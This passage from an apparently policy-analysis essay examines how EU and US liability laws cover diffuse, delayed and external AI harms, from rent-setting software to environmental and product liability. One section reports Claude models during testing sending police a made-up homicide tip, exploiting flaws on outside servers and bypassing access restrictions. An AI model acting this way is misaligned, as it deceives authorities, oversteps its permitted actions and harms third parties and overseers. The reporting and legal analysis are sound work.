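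Tenants of landlords who don't use rent-setting software may also have a claim. In *Kone*, a 2014 case about lifts, the EU's Court of Justice held that a cartel's members can owe damages to customers of companies outside the cartel, if those companies charged more because the cartel had pushed up the market price and the members could have foreseen this. The rule is unusually generous to people outside the transaction, and none of the AI tiers has a similar one.

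A single tenant still has little reason to sue over $840 a year. The EU directive on collective consumer claims doesn't cover competition damages, so whether tenants can sue together depends on the country they live in.

Software can also raise prices without the coordination needed to bring a competition case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among German petrol stations, using sudden changes in pricing to infer which had adopted algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted them.

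The petrol stations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers had to infer which ones used the software. But if both results hold, drivers or tenants could overpay without any agreement between competitors. The American case against RealPage depended on competitors' shared, nonpublic data. A tool that learned to keep prices high from public listings would be much harder to challenge.

### Repairing damage to nature

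The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes companies prevent or repair serious damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. A company must restore the site to the condition it would have been in without the damage or, if that isn't possible, improve nature somewhere else. Liability doesn't depend on anyone owning what was damaged, which makes the directive the only liability law discussed here that protects ecosystems for their own sake.

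The directive lists taking water from a river under a permit as a risky activity, so the water company whose pump schedule kills the trout is liable even if it was careful. Brown trout are not a protected species, but their death could count as damage to the river if it makes the water's ecological condition significantly worse.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2017. Gert Folk, who held fishing rights on the Mürz, an Austrian river, complained that a hydroelectric dam kept changing the water level and killing fish. The Court held that the dam's permit did not automatically excuse the damage, and that Austria had to let holders of fishing rights ask for a review of the authority's decision.

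Folk could not claim money under the directive, which gives private parties no compensation and only lets them ask the authority to act. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements can also ask, so a request to protect the trout doesn't have to come from someone with fishing rights.

Diffuse and delayed damage is harder to deal with. The directive covers diffuse pollution only where someone can establish a causal link between the damage and individual operators. If six pig farms each add a little ammonia to a bog, the authority must show what each farm did. The directive also stops applying 30 years after the emission or event that caused the damage. Suppose software leads farmers to pump too much groundwater from 2026 and the wells run dry in 2060. The directive would no longer cover the pumping done before 2030, so the authority would have to separate its effects from those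 of later pumping.

The directive is less strict about activities that are not on its list, such as fishing. A trawler's owner is liable only for damage to protected species or habitats, and only if the owner was at fault. Cod are not a protected species under the directive, so it does not cover their loss, however many the trawler catches.

Authorities have used the directive unevenly. Member states reported about 1,245 cases between 2007 and 2013, and Hungary and Poland accounted for 86% of them. Eleven countries reported none. Some of these may have relied on older national laws, but environmental damage probably wasn't that much rarer there.

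### Injuries and property

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, so a pedestrian injured by a defective self-driving car has the same right to claim as the car's owner. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. If a delivery robot ran over a family's dog, the family could claim, because the law treats the dog as their property. A farmer who lost 200 pigs because a monitoring system failed could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on the contract with the supplier.

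Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The manufacturer's liability also ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Suppose an AI controller sold in 2027 lets a factory leak a carcinogen. A neighbour who becomes ill in 2050 could still sue the controller's manufacturer, but one who becomes ill in 2055 could not, because the 25 years would have ended in 2052.

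Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objects that these rules favour material harm. She points out in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the directive excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. Pain and suffering count only alongside a harm that the directive covers, and only where national law compensates them. An applicant wrongly rejected by faulty software, or a tenant who overpays because of it, therefore gets no compensation under the directive.

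The old directive excluded property damage below €500. The new one has dropped that limit, but Wachter, like Smuha, expects many people not to sue over small losses, because they regard a slightly higher price as trivial or never learn that an algorithm affected them. There have never been many product liability cases in European courts. Wachter cites Commission figures of between 209 and 452 a year across the whole EU.

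Wachter also thinks claimants will struggle with the evidence, because they must prove both that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A manufacturer may have to disclose documents, but these can be too technical for a layperson to use. Wachter would prefer true strict liability or a full reversal of the burden of proof. The directive is a little more favourable to claimants than that criticism suggests, because a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

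There is a reasonable argument for keeping the list of harms that manufacturers must pay for narrow. If a mapping service failed for an hour, millions of people might be late, and a manufacturer that owed all of them for their lost time couldn't buy insurance. Other laws also fill some of the gaps. Victims of discrimination can use equality law, and people can claim for distress, however minor, under the EU's data protection law.

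None of this helps when a product works as intended. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a navigation app that finds a driver the quickest route down a residential street will rarely fail that test. For harms to society as a whole, Wachter proposes relying less on damages, which companies can treat as a cost of doing business, and more on mandatory redesign, outside audits and temporary bans. Those are regulators' tools, so her criticism of liability law is a reason to strengthen regulation.

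### What the withdrawn directive left open

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

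That leaves claims against deployers mostly to the national laws of 27 countries. An applicant who wants to sue an employer over a biased ranking must rely on the local courts' disclosure rules to find out how the tool worked.

The withdrawal hurt bystanders less than it might seem. As Wachter explains, the duty to disclose covered only high-risk systems, so pricing algorithms and chatbots would mostly have escaped it. Fault also requires a breach of duty, and the AI Act imposes very few duties for systems in the lower tiers. A claimant harmed by a navigation app would have had no documents to request and few breaches to allege. This weakens the case for leaving the tiers alone and relying on lawsuits, because the tiers help determine which lawsuits can succeed.

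*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for EU liability rules now that AI agents have begun to cause trouble, and a debate over who should be responsible for harm that occurs during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not help with such harm, because a manufacturer has a defence if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

### Agents on other people's systems

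On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

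The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Other actions in the same disclosure were closer to hacking. Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. In July, Anthropic had reported that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. By the October disclosure, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and planned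 to keep it off until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

These harms are external but neither diffuse nor delayed. Each has a specific victim and time, and a known developer, and liability law handles such cases best. Even so, the victims would find it hard to sue. The police lost a few minutes, and a data owner lost a fee, which is a pure economic loss. The main US federal hacking law covers intentional access, and in most cases lets a victim sue only over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. It is also far from clear whose intention counts when a model does something its developer did not ask for.

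Several members of Congress want to settle that question:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could take AI developers to court more easily, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
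- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of these proposals and would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but not liability to third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, available by 4 December, that includes the liability rule. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors have been asking for comments, so the wording may well change.

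Under a rule about unintended actions, the Philadelphia police wouldn't have to show that anyone at Anthropic had meant to mislead them, though they would still need a loss worth suing over. Victims would also have to learn what had happened. The police had the false tip in their files but did not know a machine had written it.

The rule would do little for most other non-users. A navigation app that sends cars down a side street is working as its provider intended, as is rent-setting software, and neither is the sort of frontier model the Act is about. Like the catastrophe thresholds in California and New York, the draft is designed for discrete events rather than the slow effects of ordinary use.

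A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, gives more attention to delayed harm. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discover an injury, so someone whose cancer took 30 years to appear could still sue. But the bill's strict liability is for catastrophic harm, so it again would not cover the side street example.

### Harms that fall between the laws

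Claims for harm abroad can depend heavily on property. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house stands below a glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He asked it to pay a share of the cost of flood defences equal to its share of global industrial emissions, which was under 0.5%. A German court dismissed the case in May 2025 because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%. But the court accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for damage on another continent.

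The decision makes it harder to argue that one contributor among thousands can never be responsible. But the case took ten years, and Lliuya could bring it only because he owned a house. Someone born in the valley in 2080 couldn't have brought it. A software company would be even harder to sue than RWE, because the court would first have to decide how much of an oil company's output the software had caused.

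Some harms leave no one with a legal claim. EU law guarantees a fattening pig of about 100 kilograms at least 0.65 square metres of floor, whether or not the barn has cameras. This protects each pig a little, but if a farm keeps more pigs because cameras make them easier to supervise, no law limits the increase. People who search Stack Overflow's shrinking archive have no claim either.

In other cases a suitable law exists, but companies hold the information needed to apply it. A competition authority can investigate landlords, for example, but it can't easily see what data a pricing tool combined. Requiring AI providers to share records of this kind would support the other laws without duplicating them.

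| Instrument | Diffuse harm | Delayed harm | External harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading | Yes | Yes, if the cap is low enough | Yes, wherever the damage occurs | Emissions outside the scheme, especially abroad |
| Competition law | Yes through fines, less well through lawsuits | Yes, while the victims don't know | Only for people who overpay | Prices that rise without coordination |
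| Environmental Liability Directive | Only if an authority can trace it to individual operators | Up to 30 years | Yes, including harm to nature | Ordinary species, and many small contributors |
| Product Liability Directive | Poorly | Up to 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries | Yes, for any injured person | Financial loss, wild nature, and products that work as intended |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, for a model's unintended actions | Intended uses; not yet law |
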